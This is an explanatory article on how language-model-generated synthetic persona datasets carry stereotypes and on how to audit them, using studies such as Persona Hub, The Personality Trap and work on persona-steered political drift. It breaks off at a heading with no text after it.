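# Stereotypes in synthetic persona datasets generated by language models, and how to audit them

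## What synthetic persona datasets are and what counts as a stereotype in them

A persona is a short description of an invented person. It can be a list of attributes (age, occupation, home town), a few sentences or a longer narrative. One example describes a pediatric nurse who gives children injections and looks after their safety and comfort during the procedure, without giving the nurse's gender. It comes from Persona Hub, a collection of about a billion personas that Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) presented in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. A synthetic persona dataset is a collection of personas, or of dialogues between them, written wholly or partly by a language model, called the generating model.

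Developers and researchers use a persona record like the nurse's in several ways. They put it into a prompt and ask a model for a maths problem that such a person might pose. Given a moving-company driver, the model wrote a problem about whether the truck would need refuelling between three deliveries. They also have a model play the nurse and talk to an AI assistant, as training material or as a test, or answer survey questions as the nurse in place of a human respondent. Or they pair the nurse with a second persona and have models write the conversation.

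### From Persona-Chat to Persona Hub

Product designers wrote personas long before language models could. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice among designers and marketers back to the 2000s, when teams based personas on surveys, interviews and fieldwork. This work was expensive, and the samples were small.

Dialogue researchers took up the idea with Persona-Chat, the dataset that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. Chatbots of the time learned from many speakers at once and had no consistent personality. To give them one, the team paid crowdworkers to invent 1,155 characters, each described in at least five short sentences. The workers saw a single example, a vegetarian swimmer whose father used to work for Ford. Pairs of other workers then played the characters and tried to get to know each other, producing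 10,907 dialogues. One character loves the beach and horses, is on a diet, has freshly done nails and has a father with a car dealership. None of the sentences gives a gender, though most readers will have assumed one. Synthetic-Persona-Chat later added model-written personas and dialogues to Persona-Chat.

Ge and colleagues built Persona Hub with a language model instead of crowdworkers. In their first method, Text-to-Persona, they gave the model a passage from the web and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. For example, a clinical guideline on injections for children produced a pediatric nurse. This method tends to miss people with little visibility on the web, such as children or beggars, so they added a second, Persona-to-Persona, in which they asked the model who has a close relationship with a persona it had already produced. From the nurse, the model derived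 a chronically ill child, a colleague who supports families through treatment, and a sales representative who supplies the clinic. They repeated this step six times, based on the theory that six steps of acquaintance connect any two people.

The web passage provides the topic, but the model often has to invent personal details such as gender. A textbook passage on linear independence specifies no gender, yet the resulting persona is a "she", while a text about a supposed superconductor produced a "he". Two published examples can't establish rates, but they show the step at which the model is free to choose these details.

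After the expansion, the team removed near-duplicates, first by shared words and then by similarity of meaning, with a similarity cut-off of 0.9 in both cases. That left 1,015,863,523 personas, equal to about 13% of the world's population. Deduplication does not affect any group's share, because a thousand nurses who differ enough in ward, hobby and home town are all kept, whatever their gender. The public releases are smaller. The team released 200,000 personas at first and added 370 million "expert" personas in February 2025, so work that builds on Persona Hub may use only a small part of it. *Polypersona* (2025), a project that generates synthetic survey answers, started from 200,000 of the personas and cut them down to several thousand.

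### Where the personas go

Training language models is the largest use of synthetic personas by volume. In 2024, Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1.09 million maths problems, each from a different persona, and trained a small open model, Qwen2-7B, on nearly all of them. It scored 64.9% on MATH, a standard test of competition problems, against 49.6% for the developer's own instruction-tuned version. Personas have since moved into commercial pipelines. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how the chipmaker trains language models with its own collection of some 53 million census-based personas. One model plays a user with a sampled persona and a goal, a second plays the assistant, and their exchanges teach the trained model to use software tools. NVIDIA also uses personas to vary the scenarios in logic puzzles, generate requests that a model should learn to refuse, and shape ordinary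 chat data. It even joins the records into long documents to train models on long inputs. NVIDIA likens the collection to a library, generated once and reused across training stages. This reuse saves work, but any skew in the collection can enter every stage that uses it.

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) applied the method to the way users write. They generated 743,010 personas that included typing habits and used them to restyle existing chat logs, producing about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. Other teams simulate users in live conversations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), one variant of the simulator draws a persona for each conversation to expose the assistant in training to a wider range of behaviour.

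Personas also appear in tests. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that monitor things over long periods, fills ten imitation websites and apps with 100 invented users, and the agent works from the accounts of one of them, Taylor. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) starts with a bare customer-service task, in which a shy man named Yusuf Hernandez wants a different fleece jacket, and creates a set of more difficult customers from it, including an anxious young commuter on a packed subway train.

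*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) uses the phrase "silicon samples" for model-simulated respondents that complement human ones in opinion research. *MatrAIx* (2026) extends this to the scale of the world's population, with 8.3 billion persona records, one million of them public. Each record has 1,290 dimensions. The simulated people fill in questionnaires, talk to chatbots and try out websites and apps. The make-up of the collection matters most directly in these uses, because the simulated answers are combined into a claim about a population.

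### Three levels at which a stereotype can sit

In ordinary speech, a stereotype is a generalised belief about a group. A dataset has no beliefs, so an auditor needs a definition that can be counted. For an audit, a stereotype is a pattern that links group membership to roles, traits or wording more strongly than in the baseline the auditor has chosen for comparison. The pattern can appear in the dataset's *composition*, which is each group's share of the whole dataset or of one part of it, such as an occupation. It can also appear as an *association*, which is a statistical link between two attributes across the dataset, such as ethnicity and occupation, or in the *portrayal* of a group, which is the wording and themes that describe its members.

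A small invented case has all three. Suppose a model writes ten nurses for an imaginary city. In that city one nurse in ten is a man. Four in ten have Filipino roots and the rest European ones. Three in ten hold a senior post, and the odds of holding one are the same for both groups. The model produces ten women:

| Nurse | Family origin | Post | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | European | Head of intensive care | decisive, calm in a crisis |
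| Beth | European | Head of surgical nursing | sharp clinical judgement |
| Ruth | European | Director of training | ambitious and exacting |
| Megan | European | Ward nurse | quick, studying for a specialist exam |
| Carol | European | Ward nurse | outspoken, good with equipment |
| Anne | European | Ward nurse | dry sense of humour, runs marathons |
| Liza | Filipino | Ward nurse | gentle, devoted to her patients |
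| Tess | Filipino | Ward nurse | warm, never complains |
| Marisol | Filipino | Ward nurse | tireless, sends money home |
| Grace | Filipino | Ward nurse | humble, devoted to her family |

The composition matches the city's figures exactly by origin but not by gender, since we would expect one man and there is none. Origin is also associated with post, as nurses of European descent hold all three senior posts. If the two attributes were unrelated, the expected number of Filipino nurses in senior posts would be 4 × 3 / 10, or 1.2. The portrayal differs by origin too, with the European nurses given judgement, ambitions and opinions, and the Filipino nurses given warmth and stamina. Almost every phrase in the last column is a compliment, so a search for insults would find nothing.

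Fixing a stereotype at one level doesn't fix it at the others. Changing Carol to Carl corrects the gender count but leaves Liza's career the same. Promoting Liza weakens the association between origin and job, but her description still belongs in the half of the table where people are gentle and devoted. The levels do overlap in one case. A shortage of men among nurses is a matter of composition if you look only at the nurses, but an association between gender and occupation if you look at the whole dataset.

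### Why one persona proves nothing

Tess's record, read apart from the rest of the table, describes a warm ward nurse who never complains. Such people exist and the record is coherent, so a reviewer would have no grounds to reject it. The same is true of the other nine records. The problem is in the proportions of the set, which can't be judged from a single record.

The table's ten records are also too few to rule out chance. A random draw of ten nurses from the imaginary city contains no men about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If the hospital assigned the three senior posts by lot, all three would go to European nurses one time in six. With a thousand nurses in the same proportions, chance would be an implausible explanation.

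Doan and colleagues ran into this problem while building their collection. In early versions, the most common occupation for a Swiss persona was watchmaker or software engineer, and personas from Eastern Europe and Asia leaned towards farming. One Swiss watchmaker is a plausible persona, but making watchmaking a leading profession in Switzerland is a stereotype, and the team saw it only by looking across profiles. They then drew occupations independently of region. A separate model scored each finished profile and flagged 0.2% for more than trivial stereotyping. That figure describes the collection after the change, so it doesn't show how the model would have scored the earlier watchmakers. But a model that sees one profile at a time cannot detect that an occupation appears too often across the collection.

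Conversely, a dataset with faultless proportions may include one persona that is a crude caricature, which a record-by-record check can catch.

### Harm, and what to compare with

The harm at stake is usually called representational harm, which comes from how a group is depicted or left out. It is distinct from the harm of being denied a resource such as a job or a loan. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) draws on that distinction and explains how the first kind could lead to the second. Designers use personas to think about whom a product is for. If the personas are skewed, the designers' sense of whose needs count is skewed too, and the finished product may serve some people worse. This is an argument about risk, as Lum and colleagues did not follow any product from persona to market.

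Personas can harm a group by overrepresenting it or by leaving it out. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write personas for 41 American occupations. Nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic, which repeats an old trope about who does low-status work, and Black workers were almost absent from many occupations. Such absence can be a representational harm even without a vivid stereotype. They also cite research in which people who do not see themselves in a profession are less likely to think it open to them. However, that research concerns human audiences, and nobody reads most of the personas in a training set. Those personas can do harm only through the model that learns from them or a product built with their help.

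Whether a pattern counts as a stereotype depends on the baseline, and three are in common use. Population statistics are the obvious choice for judging a dataset's composition. van der Linden and colleagues used US labour figures, which they call a "descriptive baseline rather than a normative ideal". If the hospitals of the imaginary city really did pass over Filipino nurses for promotion, a dataset that copied the city faithfully would match the statistics but reproduce the inequity and make it look like neutral fact. Official figures also have gaps. The US ones have no non-binary category and sort people into a few broad racial groups.

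Another standard is statistical independence, which requires that two attributes not vary together at all. Under it, an auditor treats any link between origin and job as suspect, even one that exists in the real world. One of the measures Lum and colleagues use is equal shares of men and women in every occupation, which amounts to independence plus an even split overall. Independence suits attributes that ought to be unrelated but fails badly for others, as in NVIDIA's example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for thirty years. Doan and colleagues removed the link between region and occupation but kept the one between occupation and digital skills.

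Neither usually works for portrayal, because no census records how often people describe nurses as gentle. The natural comparison is with human-written descriptions. But people stereotype too, as the Persona-Chat persona who loves horses and is on a diet suggests, so a model that stereotypes no more than its human baseline may still stereotype too much.

A population baseline also requires a stated target population. Batzner and colleagues reviewed 63 studies that used personas and found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated general population and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

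## How the generating model's biases enter a persona

Some of a persona's details come from the prompt, and the generating model supplies the rest. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and draws each one from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. A persona therefore takes shape one attribute at a time, and every attribute depends on the ones before it. For attributes a₁ to aₖ, the probability of the whole persona is

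p(a₁, …, aₖ) = ∏ p(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The probability of a persona is the probability of its first attribute, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability, and it also holds for people picked at random from a census. A synthetic dataset differs from the census when the model's probabilities for these attributes differ from the population's.

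In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Ang Li and colleagues give an example that starts with a 32-year-old Hispanic woman living in Texas. The model adds Mexican ancestry, Spanish as the household language, a business degree, a job as a financial analyst and moderate politics, and names her Elena Moreno. Each addition is reasonable given the previous one. But if the model adds Mexican ancestry for nearly every Hispanic woman in Texas, the dataset will contain almost no Puerto Rican or Cuban women from the state.

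Specifying an attribute in the prompt fixes only that attribute, and the model fills in the rest with its defaults. A developer who requests equal numbers of men and women will get them, but the model will still give the women jobs it associates with women.

### How small tilts compound

Suppose 70% of a population has the typical value of some attribute, but a model gives that value to 95% of its personas. With five such independent attributes, 17% of the population is typical in all five (0.7⁵), compared with 77% of the personas (0.95⁵). People who are atypical in at least three make up 16% of the population but about 0.1% of the personas. In a collection of a billion personas, the size of Persona Hub, about 2.4 million would be atypical in all five if the collection matched the population, but this model would produce about 300.

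Attributes are correlated in real people, which changes the population's figure. The model's 77% depends only on each typical value having a 95% chance when all the values before it were typical.

A rate of 95% is not an extreme assumption. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. Swapping the percentages changed its answer to B, so the model was responding to the instruction. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. Raising the temperature setting flattens the distribution before each draw, but some targets would have needed a temperature near 17, and the maximum is 2. Yet when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, the same model gave the 70/30 split correctly.

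Those are toy tasks, and nobody tells a model that is inventing a nurse what share of nurses are men. The team's survey experiment is closer to persona generation. GPT-4o answered 100 Pew Research Center opinion questions as each of 100 personas. On a subset repeated 50 times, 57% of the persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time, but this is weak evidence on its own because a real person would often repeat an answer too. The combined answers are stronger evidence. On average, 46% of them would have to move to a different option to match the real survey, compared with 22% when a single call asked the model to estimate the distribution without personas. Matching the personas to actual Pew respondents did not help.

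Modal generation is the tendency of a language model to give nearly every persona of a kind the same, most typical attribute. Van der Linden and colleagues found this in housekeeper personas, nearly all of which were Hispanic.

### Skewed text and the group that goes unnamed

A model's defaults start with its training text. The most direct check of this concerns American states. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. When asked for a distribution over the states, Claude 4 Sonnet stated probabilities that nearly matched those frequencies (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12, where zero means identical). When asked repeatedly for a single state, it kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. So a model can state fairly accurately how often text mentions something and still produce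 only the most frequent answers. The check covers states, not genders or ethnic groups, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how strong the effect is in personas. How often people write about a group is also a poor guide to the group's size.

A small amount of training text may be enough to set a model's defaults. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. In a similar case from Zhang and colleagues, three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye" all began with a woman named Elara vanishing and leaving behind a man named Liam.

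Writers also leave out details that readers would expect. They are more likely to specify gender for a "male nurse" than for a "female nurse". Linguists call the labelled group marked and the other unmarked. *Marked Personas* (2023) takes the idea from the linguist Waugh, who observed in 1982 that masculinity tends to be the unmarked default for gender and that American texts usually mention race only for people who aren't white. When a text leaves out such details, readers assume the default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites experiments in which masculine forms made listeners think of men even when they were told to take the word generically. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) describes the same tendency in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The model tended to accept that a "person" is a man, but not that a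 "person" is a woman.

A model that counted labels would write too many male nurses and too few white people, because text tends to mention that a nurse is male and omit that a person is white. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) cites evidence that such "reporting bias" does affect how models estimate rare events. But in *The Personality Trap*, a study described below, three of five models wrote populations that were about 99% white or more. Marking can explain this only if models learn to treat a person without a racial label as white. The inference test supports a similar default for gender. For race, the argument rests on observations about language rather than a count of training text, and I consider it the least certain of the proposed causes.

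### Preference training and the typical answer

After a model has learned from raw text, developers post-train it, usually first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training). Zhang and colleagues argue that these judgements favour typical answers, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process.

To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They then computed each answer's probability under a base model, meaning one without post-training. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. A difference of one standard deviation in log-probability multiplied that answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 with one base model and by 1.47 with another.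 In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time. One of those four contains GPT-4's judgements instead of people's, so human psychology can't fully explain the pattern.

The team then worked out what such a mild taste does in training. They wrote the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

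Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is its probability under the base model, α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and ε is noise. Preference training maximises this reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The optimum is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, the exponential factor cancels, leaving the base model's distribution raised to a power γ greater than one. This often applies to a persona's gender or home town, where no value is more correct than another. If the base model writes the typical value 70% of the time, a γ of 2 raises the share to 84% and a γ of 3.5 raises it to 95%.

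Sharpening makes the value that was already most likely even more likely. It cannot by itself turn a minority value into the default, so this explanation depends on the text being skewed to begin with. You also can't predict γ for a real model by putting the measured α into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Measuring the size of the effect requires experiments on trained models.

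In those experiments, preference training accounted for less of the drop in diversity than the theory suggests. Zhang and colleagues tested published checkpoints of Tulu 3, an open model, on a poem-writing task. Their diversity score, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the drop therefore came from supervised fine-tuning.

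Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage at which a model loses diversity depends on its training data. They compared versions of another open model, Olmo 3, on 15 tasks. One version, whose supervised fine-tuning used reasoning written by just two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that stage and only 4% more in preference training. A second version, trained on a broader mix, lost 38% in the first stage and 23% in the second. The second version started from the first one's supervised checkpoint, so the comparison is imperfect. Both ended with little more than a third of the original diversity. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

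Jang and colleagues also found the effect without preference training. On their toy tasks, Mistral 7B's error was 0.20 for the base model and 0.45 for the instruction-tuned version, which received only supervised fine-tuning, according to Mistral's public description. But a Qwen model further pretrained on trillions of tokens, without instruction training, sampled about as well as its base model.

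Not every model collapses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and dataset give answers that are too varied. It adds that more preference data would not remove a bias towards typical answers, because adding raters with the same taste only measures that taste more precisely. The taste for typical answers is well documented, but the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning seem to matter at least as much.

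The training that developers give a model may reward positive answers as well as typical ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it rewards positive answers, and the evidence that it does comes from the tone of finished personas.

### Verbalized sampling

If the base model's variety survives post-training, a different prompt might bring it out. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The developer then picks among the answers, at random or by the stated probabilities.

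The reasoning assumes a model that always gives the same reply to a given prompt, the most typical one. If you ask for a joke, you get the most typical joke. If you ask for five jokes, you get a list, and picking from it at random gives each joke an equal chance. If you also ask for probabilities, you get a distribution, which can resemble the one the base model learned. Jang and colleagues' result with the 70/30 split is consistent with this reasoning.

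The team tried the method on several kinds of task:

- In creative writing it raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompts. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 3.01 on a four-point scale, up from 1.83, and of poems at 2.39, up from 1.90. For jokes, though, a plain request for a list already reached 2.93.
- On 40 questions with many valid answers, such as naming a US state, the answers covered more of the possibilities and almost all remained correct.
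- In a simulation of 200 real conversations about donating to Save the Children, models played the person being persuaded, using the original participant's persona. Donations came closer to the human amounts, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on such conversations. The simulated people still used more complex language than the real ones.
- As a source of training data, 1,000 maths questions from direct prompts left small models with an average accuracy of 30.6%, below the 32.8% they had without the extra training. Questions from verbalized sampling brought them to 36.1%.

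The third task is the closest to persona data, but its personas came from the participants, and none of the tasks had a model invent a person.

It is also unclear how much the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method performed similarly to or worse than a simple request for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the simple request and 87.2% with the best verbalized version. Llama 8B covered slightly more with the probabilities, 93.8% against 92.4%.

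The method aims to recover the base model's distribution, which reflects the training text rather than the real population. It could restore the male nurses lost through sharpening, but if the training text underrepresents a group, personas drawn from a perfectly recovered distribution would underrepresent it too.

### When the model writes more of the persona

The chain rule suggests an experiment in which the model fills in more of the attributes each time, to see how far the results move. Li and colleagues did this with four kinds of persona. The first was a bare record of age, sex, race and state, sampled without a model from US census data at the real joint frequencies. For the second, a model added facts such as education, occupation and income, mostly from fixed lists. The third also had subjective fields, including personality scores, quirks, lifestyle, religion, ideology and party.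 For the fourth, the model wrote a free-form portrait from the census record. They used 1,000 census records per state and six open models, and the full collection had about a million personas.

Models then voted as these personas. With Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and voter, the census records gave the map closest to the real 2024 presidential election, which Donald Trump won. The more the model had written, the further left the electorate drifted, and with free-form portraits every state voted Democratic. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 drifted the same way, even though the models' training data presumably included those results.

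The drift also appeared in a set of 20 questions about everyday and policy choices, not just in elections. Personas with more model-written content leaned towards the more expensive but greener car, the humanities over science and engineering degrees, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There is no real survey to compare these answers with, so they show a shift but can't establish whether it is an error. The drift occurred even though the prompt for the portraits asked for diverse perspectives, and stressing neutrality in the voting prompt made no substantial difference.

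For the third kind of persona, bias enters partly through the template's party field. The model fills it in, and the simulated vote is likely to match it. The free-form prompt has no such field, and Li and colleagues point to tone instead. They scored the personas with TextBlob, a simple sentiment tool, and found that the text became more positive and more subjective as the model wrote more of it. In the portraits of Floridians, words such as "family", "community", "proud" and "love" stood out, and hardship was largely missing. They suggest that this warm, emotional tone pushes the simulated answers in a progressive direction. That is plausible, but tone and votes both shifted as the model wrote more, and the team did not test gloomier portraits of the same people, which would have shown whether tone was the cause.

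A simulated vote also depends on both the model that wrote the persona and the model that votes. No model wrote the census records, so using them alone isolates the effect of the voting model. The voting models had leanings of their own. Most leaned left, but Yi-34B-Chat, which the team examined separately, produced a strongly right-leaning map for 2020 from census records alone.

To separate the effect of the model that writes the personas from that of the model that votes, Li and colleagues ran every model's personas through all six models as voters and measured how close the simulated vote came to the real one. If you hold the voter model fixed, any change in the result between kinds of persona must come from the personas. Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is general, not specific to one model. I think this establishes that the model-written text matters, but it doesn't show that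 the text is wrong about anyone's politics. Four of the six voter models belong to the Llama family or derive from it, and they may share a tendency to mistake a cheerful portrait for a Democrat's. Having human readers guess votes from the same portraits could settle that.

### Five populations from one set of questionnaires

Li and colleagues gave their models demographic facts and let them write the opinions. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) instead gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire and had them write a persona, including gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation.

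The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no items in four scales of six items each: extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism and a "lie" scale, which detects people who present themselves too favourably. GPT-4o had simulated the 826 completed questionnaires in an earlier study modelled on a sample of 655 female and 171 male students, aged about 19 on average. The five models received only the answers. Each model generated the full population ten times, and the shares barely changed between runs.

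They also altered the answers to give every respondent the maximum psychoticism score, and generated five more populations from the altered answers. Arrows in the table lead from the original answers to the altered ones.

| Model | Women | White | Non-binary | LGBTQ+ | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 29% → 89% | 30% → 94% | 35% → 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 3% → 97% | 3% → 99% | 9% → 76% |
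| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 0.1% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 0.3% | 16% → 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 0.02% → 0.4% | 0.02% → 3% | 37% → 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 65% → 99% |

The first two columns, which give shares for the original answers, show the models' defaults clearly. Given identical questionnaires, one model wrote no women and another made 91% of its personas women, a gap the answers can't explain. The models agreed on much else. Their personas were 28 to 32 years old on average, lived mostly in large American cities and worked in educated professions, and none was Muslim or Jewish.

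The shares also suggest that the models based one attribute on another. The form asked for gender first and sexual orientation next. In Claude's original populations, 3.22% of personas were non-binary and 3.22% were LGBTQ+, and GPT-4o's two figures were also nearly equal. Both models probably gave non-binary personas an LGBTQ+ orientation and made almost everyone else heterosexual, though totals alone can't prove that these are the same personas. If so, both populations contained almost no gay men or lesbians.

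Raising psychoticism changed GPT-4o's and Claude's persona populations almost completely. The gender and orientation of GPT-3.5's personas barely changed, but the share of centrists fell from 75% to 18%. Raising neuroticism had milder effects. For example, the share of non-binary personas in GPT-4o's population rose from 29% to 40%.

Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links high psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity. Because the trait is associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, they worry that the models treat these identities as pathological. The questionnaire items also allow a milder reading, since they cover whether marriage is old-fashioned, whether debt would worry you, whether you would take drugs with strange effects and whether you prefer your own way to the rules. A model given those answers may be matching "unconventional" with "non-binary", without the idea of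 illness that the scale's name suggests. That is still a stereotype, and it leaves hardly any heterosexual rule-breakers in the dataset.

The simulated questionnaires also limit the findings. The respondents averaged 5.89 out of 6 on the lie scale, so almost all of them denied ever cheating at a game or taking even a pin that belonged to someone else. Real respondents may well admit to more, and the team did not test how the models would handle their answers. The positive tilt may have already entered when the questionnaires were simulated. Amidei and colleagues cite research in which language models shifted towards socially desirable answers on personality tests once they could infer that they were being tested. All five models also date from 2024 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence of the rates in current models.

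The comparison between the five models is still valid despite these limits, since all of them received the same answers. GPT-3.5 and the small Llama may have changed the personas' gender and orientation little partly because they ignored the altered trait. When the new personas retook the questionnaire, those from the small Llama scored 2.75 out of 6 on psychoticism and those from GPT-3.5 scored 3.12, compared with 4.75 for GPT-4o's and 5.51 for Claude's. But Llama 3.1 70B's personas scored 4.50, close to GPT-4o's, and 94% of them were men and 97% heterosexual. A model could therefore express the trait without changing gender or orientation the way GPT-4o did, so the link between them came from GPT-4o and not from the questionnaire.

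## How stereotypes enter dialogues written from personas

A persona record contains no speech, so a model that turns two records into a conversation has to write everything the two people say, which means giving them concerns, manners and opinions. In some pipelines one model writes the whole script, and in others two models take turns, each with its own persona.

Joan and Liza are two of the ten nurses in the table. Joan is of European descent, heads intensive care, and is decisive and calm in a crisis. Liza has Filipino roots, works on a ward, and is gentle and devoted to her patients. A developer might ask a model to write a short conversation between them on a night shift.

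| Point in the conversation | What the records provide | What the model might invent |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Nothing | Liza wants leave to visit family in Manila |
| Opening | Joan's higher rank | Joan calls Liza over and asks the questions |
| Register | Nothing | Liza says "ma'am" and uses a few words of Tagalog |
| Opinions | Nothing | Liza doesn't mind extra shifts |
| Disagreement | "Decisive" and "gentle" | Joan refuses the leave and Liza accepts it |
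| Ending | Nothing | Liza thanks Joan for her time |

None of these inventions would stand out in one conversation, but if most of the dataset's Filipino nurses talked about Manila and gave way, the dialogues would contain a stereotype that the records did not. One conversation also can't show why Liza gave way, because she and Joan differ in rank, origin and temperament. To find out, you would have to change one attribute at a time, for example by making Liza the head of intensive care.

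The model may also have to invent basic facts about the speakers. *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* describes 40 plastic surgery scenarios whose prompts did not specify a gender. All 40 patients were women, and none was a child or over 65. Even if nine in ten such patients were women, 40 independent draws would all be women only about 1.5% of the time.

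### When identity becomes the topic

Much of the evidence on topics and register comes from single replies. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 American identities based on race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The models were told to speak from the perspective of the same identities. For each identity and question, the study collected 100 free-text answers from members, 100 from imitators and 100 from each model.

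The team then tested whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or those of imitators, using six measures of distance that covered the wording, meaning and ratings of the answers. For the question of what life is like for a member of the group, four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and only 15 for White people. The effect did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic.

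These counts show how consistent the tendency was, but not how large it was. The six measures also provide less independent evidence than the counts suggest, because all six used the same answers.

Wang and colleagues attribute the tendency to training text, which rarely identifies its author's demographics. Text that mentions a group is often written about its members by outsiders. This fits the result for White people, who seldom mention their own race, so outsiders may write much of the text that mentions it. It would also explain why GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, brought up not being able to see the crowds at the border.

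The same thing happens with register. GPT-4 used openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Oh, honey" when playing a Black woman, and "Hey buddy" when playing a White man. In *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication*, which set out to simulate African American Vernacular English in clinical dialogues, a demographic cue alone led GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 to produce features of the dialect, but they missed some of its grammar and did not capture its full diversity. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that models switched languages during simulations only when the persona was Hispanic. Liza's Tagalog would be a similar case.

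Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure, which they call flattening. A hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on a rating scale. On life as a non-binary person, the models repeatedly described the hardship of having one's pronouns ignored, whereas one participant described using both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature didn't solve the problem. At 1.4 it wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than the human ones. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often made answers more like those of group members, but names helped less for White personas.

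These models date from 2023, but later work has found related problems. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, non-White personas dwelt on heritage and culture, and Black personas on strength and resilience, though less so with interview-style prompts. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four models on surveys from two domains and found that all four tied answers too closely to demographics. The models also predicted individuals' answers no better than a lookup table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics.

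### Opinions that the model pulls back

The records of Joan and Liza contain no opinions, so the model has to invent them. Even when a record states an opinion, the dialogue may not reflect it. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) studies "incongruous personas", in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Such people are common. In one Pew survey, 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

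The team created personas by combining 60 opinions from Pew surveys with political leaning, race or gender, and had seven models write statements as those personas. GPT-4 then judged which side each statement supported. Its judgements closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200 statements.

| Type of persona | Statements matching the assigned opinion, typical combination | Unusual combination |
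|---|---|---|
| Political | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap is 9.7 percentage points. For an unusual political persona, about one in four statements supported the opposite of the opinion in the prompt. This is more serious than filling in an unspecified detail with a default, because the developer had specified the opinion. In a dialogue dataset, a persona record could pass an audit of unusual trait combinations even if the persona's speech was typical.

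GPT-3.5 followed persona instructions best overall, and for gender it did as well with unusual combinations as with typical ones. But its statements were also the least varied, scoring 0.19 for differences in meaning, compared with 0.54 for the most varied model. A model can therefore give a persona the right opinion and still express it in nearly the same way every time. All seven models are old, and the size of the gap may well have changed.

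### How one persona describes another

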